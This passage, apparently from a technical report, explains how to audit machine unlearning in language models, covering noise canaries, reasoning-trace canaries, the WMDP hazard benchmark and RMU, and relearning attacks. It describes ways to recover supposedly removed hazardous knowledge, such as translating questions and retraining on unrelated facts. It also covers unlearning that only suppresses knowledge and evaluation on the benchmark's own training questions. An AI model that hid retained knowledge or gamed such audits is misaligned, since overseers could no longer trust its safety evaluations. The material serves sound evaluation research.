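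Before the test, the auditor uses her access to run the whole cycle 50 times with splits she knows. For each example in the pool, she records the unlearned model's confidence in the right answer. She then fits one bell curve to the values from runs in which the model had trained on the example and another to the values from runs in which it had not. In the test, she checks which curve better fits each example's new confidence value and adds up this evidence over the examples in a batch. If the curves fit badly, she will guess less well and her bound will be lower, but it will still be valid.

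This practice requires a lot of computation. Each cycle of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour for a small image classifier, and the auditor needed 60 cycles for each heuristic method. The developer in the running case cannot pretrain a large language model 60 times. At most, the institute could ask for such an audit on a much smaller model, or on a short round of fine-tuning.

### From correct guesses to a bound

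The conversion starts from the fact that the reference model is the same for every split. Call two possible splits s and t. If U is certified with δ = 0, the model that results from s is within a factor e^ε of the reference, and so is the model that results from t. Chaining the two inequalities gives, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[model from s ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[model from t ∈ S]

The auditor calculates her guesses from the model, so the same limit applies to them. A procedure that takes a secret as input and satisfies this inequality for every pair of possible secrets has local differential privacy. Randomised response, the survey technique mentioned earlier, is the classic example. In the audit, the secret is the split and the privacy parameter is 2ε.

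Suppose there are N equally likely splits. Seeing the model can then raise the probability of the true split from 1/N to at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1)

Six batches, for example, allow 20 balanced splits, so a blind guess finds the right one 5% of the time. The limit on the auditor's chance of finding it is 28% at ε = 1, 74% at ε = 2 and 95% at ε = 3. For partly correct guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues count the splits that agree with the auditor's labels in exactly u places and multiply that count by the same limit to get the largest probability of u correct guesses. They then calculate how unlikely the auditor's average score over all the runs would be, find the largest local-privacy parameter they can rule out at 95% confidence, and divide it by two to get ε_LB.

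The method works only for δ = 0. When δ is above zero, chaining the inequalities enlarges it to (1 + e^ε)δ. The counting step then multiplies δ by the number of ways the auditor could have labelled the batches. In the main image experiment that number has more than 1,900 digits, so even a δ of one in ten billion would make the bound useless. Certified methods that add Gaussian noise usually have a small positive δ. Strictly speaking, a positive ε_LB from this audit therefore cannot refute their claims, because it rules out only a guarantee with δ = 0.

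### What the audit found for heuristic methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran the audit on two small models. One was an image classifier with about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Its pool held 4,500 images, each treated as a separate batch, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses. The pool and the retain set came from the same classes when the data was split randomly, and shared at most one class when it was split by class. The other model predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Its pool held the lines of 33 roles, cut into 400 pieces, and the auditor made 100 guesses.

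| Unlearning method | ε_LB, images, random split | ε_LB, images, split by class | ε_LB, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculated step plus noise (Hessian-based) | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Alternating reversed and ordinary training | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Reversed training on the forget set, then further training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |

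An auditor can reach these numbers without guessing almost perfectly. By the theorem, an auditor who got 60% of 3,000 guesses right in each of ten runs would report an ε_LB of about 30, and one who got 70% right would report about 123. The model evidently still held information about the forget set as a whole, even though each image leaked only a little.

The Hessian-based method in the first row failed, with the highest bound in the study, even though it comes with a proof. Like the proof of Basaran and colleagues, this one requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to a neural network such as this classifier. An institute that saw the word "certified" in the developer's report would have to check that the model meets the conditions of the proof.

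Adding more noise lowered the bound but also made the classifier less accurate. With a noise level of 0.001, the bound was 142.5 and the classifier got 51% of test images right. At 0.005, the bound was 28.5 and accuracy was 42%. At 0.01, the bound fell to 0.2, but accuracy was down to 19%. A low bound therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how well the model still works.

The third and fourth methods did badly on images, but the fourth left almost no detectable trace on Shakespeare. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also found that the alternating method's results depended heavily on its settings. When the images were split by class, the bound was zero if every second update ran in reverse and 66 if every fifth did. So a good result for one model, dataset and setting is weak evidence about another.

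The split by class also separates the trace of the data from the skill. After reversed training on the forget set, the classifier recognised fewer than 3% of the forget images because it could barely name their classes any more, but the bound was still 86. Anyone who tested only the skill would have concluded that the unlearning had worked, even though the model's confidence values still revealed which images it had trained on.

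### Why certified methods scored near zero

The study's main success was model clipping, a certified method for neural networks. It trains on the retain set while repeatedly limiting the size of the weights and adding noise, then continues with ordinary training. The bound was about zero at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. An ε that large gives no practical guarantee, so the proof can't explain the result. Either the method removes far more than its proof can establish, or the audit was too weak to find what remained.

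Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the certified methods using six batches of 750 images and 100 test runs. With this setup, ε_LB would have been only about 3.2 even if the auditor had identified the right split every time. The ceiling of 4.0 they mention for ten perfect runs is the local-privacy parameter before they halve it.

In another experiment by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the bound fell as batch size grew. For reversed training on the forget set, the highest bound was 90 with single images, 65 with batches of ten, 13 with batches of 100 and 1.3 with batches of 500. They describe a sharp separation between certified and heuristic methods, but they tested the heuristic ones on images with single-image batches and the certified ones with batches of 750. They chose large batches for the certified methods because the noise in those methods hides the signal from any single image, and they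 gave the auditor a stronger guessing method that compares all 20 splits at once. These choices are sensible for detecting a faint signal, but they mean that the near-zero results and the results of 80 or more came from different tests.

The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model, trains it on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its bounds were also small. But its proof requires every update to use the entire dataset, and a classifier trained this way reached only about 4% accuracy, so it had learned very little that an auditor could find.

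To see how much of the gap came from the auditor, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested simple convex problems in which the auditor could inspect the weights directly. They used the variant definition with an empty forget set, which needs no halving. In a linear regression with added noise, the audit gave a lower bound of 2.5 when the proven ε was 10, and 9.5 when it was 50. In a model with one parameter and a cubic loss, the audit gave a lower bound of only 2.3 when the proven ε was 100.

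Much of that difference arises because the proofs base the noise on Δ, the greatest possible distance between the unlearned and the retrained weights. In the cubic problem, the actual distance was 22% of Δ, so the noise was several times larger than necessary. In a logistic regression, the distance was 0.003% of Δ, and the bound was zero. A low bound can therefore mean that the method protects better than its proof guarantees. The auditor could confirm this here by measuring the distance, which usually isn't possible with a neural network.

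### Random noise as a canary

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed a test that needs only one training run. They call its planted examples Gaussian poisons, because they adapted the idea from data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change a model's behaviour. These poisons are meant to be harmless and only to leave a recognisable trace.

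The auditor picks some training examples at random and adds random noise to each one. She slightly changes the pixels of an image or the embeddings of a text, which are the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. She draws each number in the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and records it. The developer trains the model on the altered examples and later runs the unlearning algorithm with those examples as the forget set.

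The auditor then takes the original version of each example, without the noise, and calculates the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. This gradient, g, shows how the loss would change if she altered each pixel or embedding value slightly. If ξ is the recorded noise, her test statistic is

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ · ‖g‖)

The inner product ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the gradient g and the noise ξ entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how much the two point in the same direction. The norm ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.

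Under the null hypothesis, the model holds no trace of ξ, so g and ξ are independent. For any fixed g, their inner product is a weighted sum of normally distributed values, with mean zero and standard deviation σ·‖g‖. Dividing by σ·‖g‖ gives a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This holds for every model and every kind of data, so the auditor needs neither a retrained reference model nor practice runs. The random noise takes the place of the coin toss. When a model does hold a trace, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the values still follow a normal distribution with about the same standard deviation, but with a mean above zero.

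The test can be strong even when each canary provides little evidence. Suppose the mean canary value after unlearning is 0.3. If the auditor flags every canary with a value above 2.33, which 1% of values exceed by chance, she will catch only about 2% of them. But with 750 canaries, the average value has a standard deviation of only 0.037 under the null hypothesis, so an average of 0.3 would be eight standard deviations from zero, which chance could not plausibly explain.

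### Eight methods, and traces that a standard test missed

Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 1.5% of the training data for ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and for a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They tried eight unlearning methods, including further training on the retain set, reversed training on the forget set, retraining only the last layers, and reducing the weights that matter most for the forget set. They allowed each method up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. This is generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a frontier model is still a great deal of money.

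They first ran a standard membership test on the image classifier, which labels an example as training data when the model's loss on it is low. At a false positive rate of 1%, this test found few of the forgotten examples, so most of the methods appeared to have worked. The noise test, run on the same models at the same false positive rate, found traces after every method. Most methods had therefore appeared to work because the standard test was weak.

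Some methods greatly reduced the noise trace on one of the two models. Retraining the last layers worked fairly well on GPT-2. Further training with added noise did too, but it lowered test accuracy by about 10%. Reversed training helped on the image classifier but failed on GPT-2. No method succeeded in all the tests.

The researchers also planted conventional poisons, and the unlearning methods performed differently against them. With 750 poisons of a kind that lowers overall accuracy, the image classifier's accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. Further training on the retain set raised accuracy to 87.7%, but it generally failed to remove the noise canaries or the poisons that make a model misjudge particular inputs. An auditor who planted only one kind of canary could therefore pass a method that fails to remove other kinds.

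Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisons survive unlearning. Poisons may move the model further than ordinary examples do, so that a short unlearning run cannot fully reverse the change. They may also move it in directions that the retain set does not affect, so further training on that set would never undo the change. Experiments with simple linear and logistic models supported both ideas, but the evidence on distance came from the two conventional kinds of poison, not from the noise canaries. If the explanations are right, noise canaries could be harder to remove than ordinary documents, and a failed noise test would not prove that the documents left an equally strong trace.

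The test is still in use, and it can now be passed. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) reported in *Forget What Comes Next* that their method, PINT, was the only one in their comparison to make the noise undetectable with almost no loss of general performance.

### Noise planted during pretraining

The developer in the running case would need to plant canaries during pretraining, when the model learned virology. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) showed that this is practical. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained versions of OLMo-2, a fully open family of language models, from scratch and included ten experiments in the same training run. One experiment added noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 to the embeddings of randomly chosen texts once every 1,000 training steps. The noise affected about 210 million tokens, or 0.1% of the data. The largest model had 2.7 billion parameters,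 but the reported detection results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens.

They calculated the same statistic as in the unlearning study. Its mean rose above zero for texts with planted noise and stayed around zero for texts the model had not trained on. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate was above 1% throughout the run. Among canaries that appeared only once, noise was easier to detect than a rare token, the secret that had done best in their replication of Panda and colleagues' work. Ordinary texts that appeared once gave no usable signal.

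The model answered 55.15% of 10,000 benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a version without any of the ten experiments, so a developer would have little reason to object that noise canaries would degrade a model. Access is harder to arrange, because someone has to insert the noise during training and later calculate gradients from the finished weights.

Bordt and Pawelczyk did not apply unlearning, but they found that noise planted late in training was easier to detect than noise planted earlier, so traces of early canaries appear to fade without any unlearning. An institute that found no trace after unlearning would therefore need the result of the same test from before unlearning to judge whether unlearning had removed it. If the dangerous documents were spread over the whole training run, the canaries should be too, since late canaries alone would be weak evidence about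 documents from the beginning.

Another of the ten experiments shows why the planted material should be random. The researchers took 1,000 passages that an existing OLMo model could complete word for word and removed every exact copy from the training data. A new model trained on the remaining data still completed 74.4% of the passages word for word. Many were software licences and other standard texts, which exist in many slightly different versions. If a developer deleted such a passage and the institute found that the model could still recite it, that would not prove the deletion had failed. Random noise has no near copies elsewhere in the data, so a model cannot reconstruct it in this way.

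### Canaries in reasoning traces

Before answering, reasoning models write out their working in a separate passage called a reasoning trace. Researchers have noticed that after unlearning, a model sometimes no longer gives the forgotten information in its answer but still writes it in the trace. This could mean that the weights hold a hidden memory, which an auditor who reads only the answers would miss. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), a workshop paper at ICML 2026, examines whether that conclusion follows.

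The researchers invented 60 authors, each with a short biography and a distinctive canary phrase, such as the title of a novel followed by details about it. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, to restate each biography in its reasoning trace and then in its answer. They then applied negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method that makes chosen responses less likely than they were in the original model. They targeted only the answers, not the traces, as designers of older unlearning methods would have done. Finally, they gave the model the first six words of a canary phrase and checked whether the full phrase appeared in the answer or in the trace.

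Before unlearning, the answer contained the phrase for all 60 authors. Afterwards, the answer contained it for 60% of them, while the trace still contained it for 83%. This gap of 23 percentage points looks like the hidden memory.

As a control, Li and colleagues kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's own trace with a short sentence that did not contain the canary, such as "Completing a fact about this author". The share of answers with the full phrase fell from 60% to 37%, a drop as large as the gap between trace and answer. With an empty trace, it fell to 20%. Because the answers depended heavily on the text in the model's context, the gap could not directly measure what the weights held.

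The outputs supported the same conclusion. In 14 cases, the phrase appeared in the trace but not in the answer. In 12 of those, the answer only repeated the six words of the question and stopped. The unlearning had apparently taught the model to end its answers early, while the trace continued as before.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the control had the opposite effect. The gap was 18 points, and replacing the reasoning trace raised the share of answers with the full phrase from 68% to nearly 100%. The second model clearly still remembered almost all the canaries, but its own reasoning had interfered with its answers. The control can therefore reveal that a model remembers canaries, as well as cast doubt on evidence that it does.

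The measure failed on a related model with eight billion parameters. Unlearning had no effect on this model, and every answer still contained the canary. But the model left out the marker that ends the trace in at least 60% of its outputs, so the scoring program counted the whole text as the answer. The resulting gap was minus 92 points. It would have been plus 92 if the program had counted those texts entirely as trace.

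Li and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on where the trace ends. They fed the model each canary phrase one token at a time and checked whether its top prediction for the next token was right. In the first experiment, it was right for at least 90% of the tokens after unlearning, whichever text stood in for the trace. A model that had never seen these invented phrases would be unlikely to do so well, which suggests that much of the memory had survived. The researchers do not draw that conclusion because they had planted all 60 authors, which left them no baseline for how well the model would predict a similar phrase about an author it had never seen. If they had written 120 authors and flipped a coin to decide whether to plant each one, the 60 or so left out would have provided that baseline.

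## Hazard benchmarks and how they compare with canary tests

Invented authors and random noise make good canaries because they are unrelated to any real subject. A canary test therefore contains no questions about viruses or malware, but the institute in the running case wants to know about virology. Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with a benchmark, and the standard one in unlearning research is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

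### What WMDP asks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public measure of hazardous knowledge, designed to avoid being hazardous itself. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models, which list the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions that someone taking those steps would run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

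The team could not publish the most dangerous knowledge, such as working instructions for a weapon, and did not want models to lose textbook biology. The questions therefore cover material between the two, including precursors to the dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics. The team assumed that a model without this knowledge would also lack the most dangerous knowledge. The paper's sample question is about which mutation often arises when poliovirus grows in cell culture.

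This assumption has been tested directly once. The team that wrote the biology questions withheld 122 that contained sensitive information. Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This result supports using WMDP as a proxy, but it comes from one small model and from questions in the same format.

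To score a model, the evaluator shows it a question with four options, labelled A to D, and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model generates no text and gets no worked examples. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a high score doesn't prove danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model but weaker after unlearning, because engineers have trained the model specifically to do badly on such material.

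### How RMU works

Together with the benchmark, Li, Pan and colleagues released an unlearning method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It acts on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for each token and passes to the next layer. The engineer picks one fairly early layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed. She then trains the model on two kinds of text with this loss:

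forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over tokens t in harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

h_old and h_new are the chosen layer's activations before and during unlearning. The forget loss pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, so the later layers receive almost no usable information. The retain loss keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. The number c sets the size of the target vector, and α the weight of the retain loss. For Zephyr, the team used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and needed at most 500 small batches of text.

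An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction supposed to resemble a novice's understanding. A random direction worked just as well, because the benefit came from making the activations larger.

The hazardous text came from the biology papers used to write the questions and from passages on hacking on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the harmless text came from Wikipedia. The method never used the questions themselves, so a fall in the score had to come from generalisation. RMU changes weights in only three layers, and Li, Pan and colleagues concede that it may obscure the knowledge more than remove it.

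### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the 2024 results as percentages of correct answers. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing yields 25% on all three tests.

| Model, before → after RMU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

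Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The best of them on biology only lowered the model's accuracy to 43.8%, and it also lowered its MMLU score by seven points. RMU did more damage in subjects close to its target than on MMLU overall. Zephyr's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and Yi's on computer security fell from 84% to 46%.

Newer methods have closed most of the remaining gap to 25%. Shkabrii and colleagues used PINT to lower a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score went from 75.2% to 75.0%. Two papers from November 2026 describe other methods. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) beat RMU on both biology and cybersecurity with slightly better MMLU scores, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports hazard scores close to guessing.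 A developer can now get a WMDP score near 25% with little loss on MMLU, at least on open models of moderate size.

That makes the score less informative about removal. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, with a loss of less than one point on MMLU. If the developer in the running case published such a model, anyone could switch the redirection off.

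*EvoMU* (2026), which describes an automatic search for unlearning objectives, accordingly treats WMDP as a test of suppression, not of the removal of memorised content. Its experiment illustrates a further problem, because the forget set consisted of WMDP's biology questions and the model was then tested on the same questions it had been trained to unlearn. An institute that receives a low score should ask whether the developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions.

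### How precise a score is

The standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of test questions. The following figures use p = 25%.

| Set of questions | Number | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 |
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.2 |
| Chemistry | 408 | 2.1 |
| Dual-use virology (part of biology) | 228 | 2.9 |
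| Private biology questions | 122 | 3.9 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. After RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2% on biology, which is five standard errors above the 25% expected by chance. It was therefore not simply guessing, although Li, Pan and colleagues describe the result as near random. PINT's 27.6% on cybersecurity is 2.7 standard errors above chance.

To correct a score for guessing, suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random from the four options on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25%)/75%. By this measure, Zephyr could answer 52% of the biology questions before RMU and 8% afterwards. Even a score of exactly 25% would be compatible with a true accuracy of 27.4%, which corresponds to a k of about 3%.

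The standard error estimates how much the score might have differed with other questions of the same kind. It treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, which is only roughly true, because experts chose them and then dropped the most sensitive ones. It doesn't account for the format of the questions, how hard evaluators try to draw out what the model knows, or tasks the benchmark leaves out.

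Question format can change a score by far more than the standard error. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested the unlearned Zephyr model that Li, Pan and colleagues had released. Under their procedure, the model scored 14.6% on biology, less than half the published 31.2%, mainly because it often gave no usable answer. It was right on 39% of the questions it answered. Translating the questions into Hindi raised its overall score to 29.3%.

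A Llama 3 model unlearned with an older method, LLMU, scored 37.4% when the questions were in Hindi, up from 3.0%. Other changes in score were less meaningful. The largest relative increase Doshi and Stickland report, 1,750%, took a model from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. Such a rise may only mean the model had started answering again.

Tests that use written answers can also give different results from multiple-choice tests. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) present LIRA, a method that trains a model to represent dangerous requests internally as if they were harmless. They applied three methods to Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and measured its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and its loss on correct written answers about offensive hacking.

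| Method | Change in multiple-choice accuracy, in points | Increase in loss on written answers |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | −24.0 | 1.7 |
| LIRA | −21.2 | 5.4 |
| Gradient difference (reversed training plus ordinary training) | −1.1 | 35.5 |

RMU looks best on multiple choice and worst on written answers. Gradient difference made the correct written answers extremely unlikely but hardly affected the choice among options. Ranking the methods by one of these measures gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by the other.

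Coverage is also uneven. About 1,240 of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing an attack, and only 20 concern reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target. The biology questions cover some practical knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but choosing among four options can't show whether a model could guide someone through a whole project.

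### Why 25% may be the wrong target

Most papers treat 25% as the goal, since a model with no knowledge of the answers should score no higher. This assumes that every question tests something dangerous. Easley and Farquhar had people review a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions, and the reviewers judged 20 harmless. These included questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which one compresses files.

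A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer those 20. Gemma's accuracy before unlearning was 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

The harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest, so the right target may be higher. If the model got all 20 right, it would score 37%, the level that LIRA reached. The sample is small, so sampling error alone could put the lower figure anywhere from about 28% to 33%. Other readers might also disagree about which questions are harmless. Still, a cybersecurity score of 25% probably means the model has lost some ordinary computing knowledge.

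Well-informed guessing can raise the proper target further. Easley and Farquhar found an example in TOFU, an unlearning benchmark about fictitious authors. Gemma had never trained on text about these authors, yet it picked the right answer more than 63% of the time, compared with 17% for blind guessing among six options. One question asked how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels, and only one option mentioned Chile's history and culture. The others mentioned things like Zen gardens and Egyptian myths. Easley and Farquhar removed such questions from TOFU before using it.

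A retrained reference would show directly what score to expect from a model that had never seen the hazardous documents. Nobody has one for WMDP, because the models acquired this knowledge in general training, which is the reason Shkabrii and colleagues give for using 25% instead. TOFU has retrained references, and they score above zero. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked such a model about two authors left out of its training, its answers still contained 41% of the words in the correct answers. It got one author's gender and birthplace right, perhaps by inferring them from the name.

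The choice between the two targets depends on what the developer claims. Suppose a model retrained without the virology papers would score 40% on WMDP biology because it learned from textbooks and other legitimate sources. An unlearned model that scored 40% would match the reference on this test, and a claim about deleted data might be true. But the institute would still have a model that could answer about a fifth of the questions without guessing. To satisfy the institute, the developer would have to push the score below the reference and remove knowledge that the retain set supports.

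Scoring below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four answers, is no improvement either. A model that scores significantly below chance must still hold some information about the right answers, because its choices depend on them. *EvoMU* nevertheless counts every further fall in accuracy as better forgetting.

### One study that used both tests

The study that introduced PINT comes closest to a direct comparison of WMDP with canaries. Shkabrii and colleagues tuned PINT and six other unlearning methods on eight benchmarks, including the two larger parts of WMDP and the Gaussian-noise test. This test checks whether a model's gradients still line up with noise planted in its training data.

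At each position in a text, a language model turns the preceding words into a list of numbers and predicts the next token from that list. If it has memorised a passage, those numbers carry information about what comes next. PINT adjusts the weights to make the numbers and the next tokens in the forget set as nearly independent as possible. It measures their dependence with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. A second loss term, much like RMU's retain loss, protects the model's processing of other text.

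Shkabrii and colleagues also proved a bound that links this statistic to memorisation:

share of forget-set tokens predicted correctly − share expected from guessing ≤ C · √HSIC

The factor C depends on the model and could in principle grow as HSIC falls, but in the experiments it never grew enough to cancel the gain. The bound limits only how well the model can reproduce the forgotten text, so the model could still describe the subject in other words.

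They tried about 2,400 settings and compared each method's whole trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, because the method that looks best at one setting can look worse at another. They scored each trade-off from 0 to 1, where 1 means reaching the target with no loss of usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. The two tests that are relevant here had quite different set-ups.

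| | WMDP | Gaussian-noise canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 2.7 billion parameters |
| Forget set | Biology papers and hacking passages | 48 training texts with planted noise |
| Measure of forgetting | Share of questions answered correctly | How well the test separates planted noise from fresh noise |
| Target | 25% | No better than chance |
| Measure of usefulness | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity on 1,000 ordinary texts |
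| Weights that PINT and RMU could change | Parts of three layers | Everything except the output layer |

On the canaries, PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with 63% for the best of the other six methods. Usefulness here means the original model's perplexity divided by the unlearned model's, so perplexity rose by about 10% under PINT and by at least 59% under the others. PINT did not lead the best other method by this much on any other benchmark, including both parts of WMDP.

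The hazard benchmarks and canary tests differ most on RMU. In the 2024 results, RMU lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy most of the way to chance and its MMLU score by one point. In the canary tests, it was among the methods that kept at most 63% of the model's usefulness. The losses in MMLU score and usefulness are not on the same scale, however, because a model's perplexity can rise a good deal without a matching loss on multiple-choice questions.

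The rankings therefore differ, at least in the size of the gaps between methods, but the study can't establish why. The tests may measure different things, or the methods may behave differently on Zephyr and OLMo-2. No model went through both tests, so the results don't show whether a model that passes one is likely to pass the other.

"Undetectable" is also a weaker result than it sounds. With 48 canaries, the average test value has a standard deviation of 0.14 when there is no trace. If a trace raised the average to 0.3, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about two-thirds of the time. With the 750 canaries of the earlier example, the test would almost always detect it. The 48 texts were also the entire forget set, whereas in the running case the canaries would be scattered among thousands of virology documents, and the unlearning method would have to handle all of them at once.

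Another experiment in the study avoids the problem of different models by measuring the same unlearned models in two ways. It used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget a set of BBC news articles, and tested whether each model could still continue the articles word for word and whether it could answer questions about the events they reported. On word-for-word reproduction, the model unlearned with PINT matched one retrained without the articles and kept 91% of its usefulness. On the questions, every method reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third before reaching the retrained model's level. The text was therefore much easier to remove from these models than the facts. The reproduction measure is not a canary test, but like one it tests for specific text rather than knowledge of the subject.

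### What each test can find that the other misses

A canary test can detect training traces that a benchmark misses. The model with redirected activations would score near chance on WMDP, but its weights never changed. If the developer had planted noise in its training data, an auditor who calculated gradients from the weights alone would find the same traces as before. Similarly, the image classifier could barely name its forgotten classes but still revealed which pictures it had trained on.

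WMDP measures knowledge from any source, including textbooks that the developer never tried to remove. Unlike canaries, it needs no preparation, so the institute could run it on the developer's finished model in an afternoon.

The auditor knows how noise canaries should score when no trace of them remains, but nobody knows what a properly unlearned model should score on WMDP. However, a low WMDP score does put an upper limit on how many questions of that kind the model can answer in that format, while an ε_LB of zero doesn't limit how much remains.

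## Relearning attacks and the durability of removal

The upper limit a WMDP score gives applies only to the model as the developer delivered it. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them, and a little further training sometimes restores what unlearning seemed to remove. A relearning attack tests for this recovery.

If a model regains virology knowledge through further training, that alone is weak evidence that the knowledge was never removed, because any capable model can learn virology from enough virology text. But if the knowledge returns after much less training than a comparable model would need to learn it for the first time, then much of it was still in the weights after unlearning. The comparable model must have the same related knowledge, since a model that knows cell biology will learn virology faster than one that doesn't, even if neither has read a virology paper.

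Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by training on data that cannot teach the facts they test.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built such a test from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the training data reflected that. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

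I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that cannot be inferred from each other, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They applied unlearning to all of these facts and divided them at random into five groups of 157. The attacker then trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups give no information about the fifth, if the model answers the fifth group's questions better than chance, the information must have come from its weights. The attack can work because unlearning often trains a model to withhold a whole class of facts, and training it on some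 of them can make it stop withholding the rest.

The main experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three sets of facts from pretraining: twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions that shared little information with each other. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

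recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of facts. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

The measure doesn't correct for guessing, but a correction would not change the conclusion. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6% after retraining. The formula used earlier for WMDP would lower these scores to 60% and 49%, so about four-fifths of the knowledge would still be there. Retraining also brought back most of the dates when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on other knowledge dropped to 25%.

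### Facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on the randomly chosen birth years of invented people. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers.

A rate below 35% is close to the lowest possible, so the attack recovered almost no remaining knowledge of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, a model with no trace of them would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

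Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those from pretraining. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and an earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result. In that version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after every removal method. A conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and when Deeb and Roger replaced them, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

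### Recovery without relevant data

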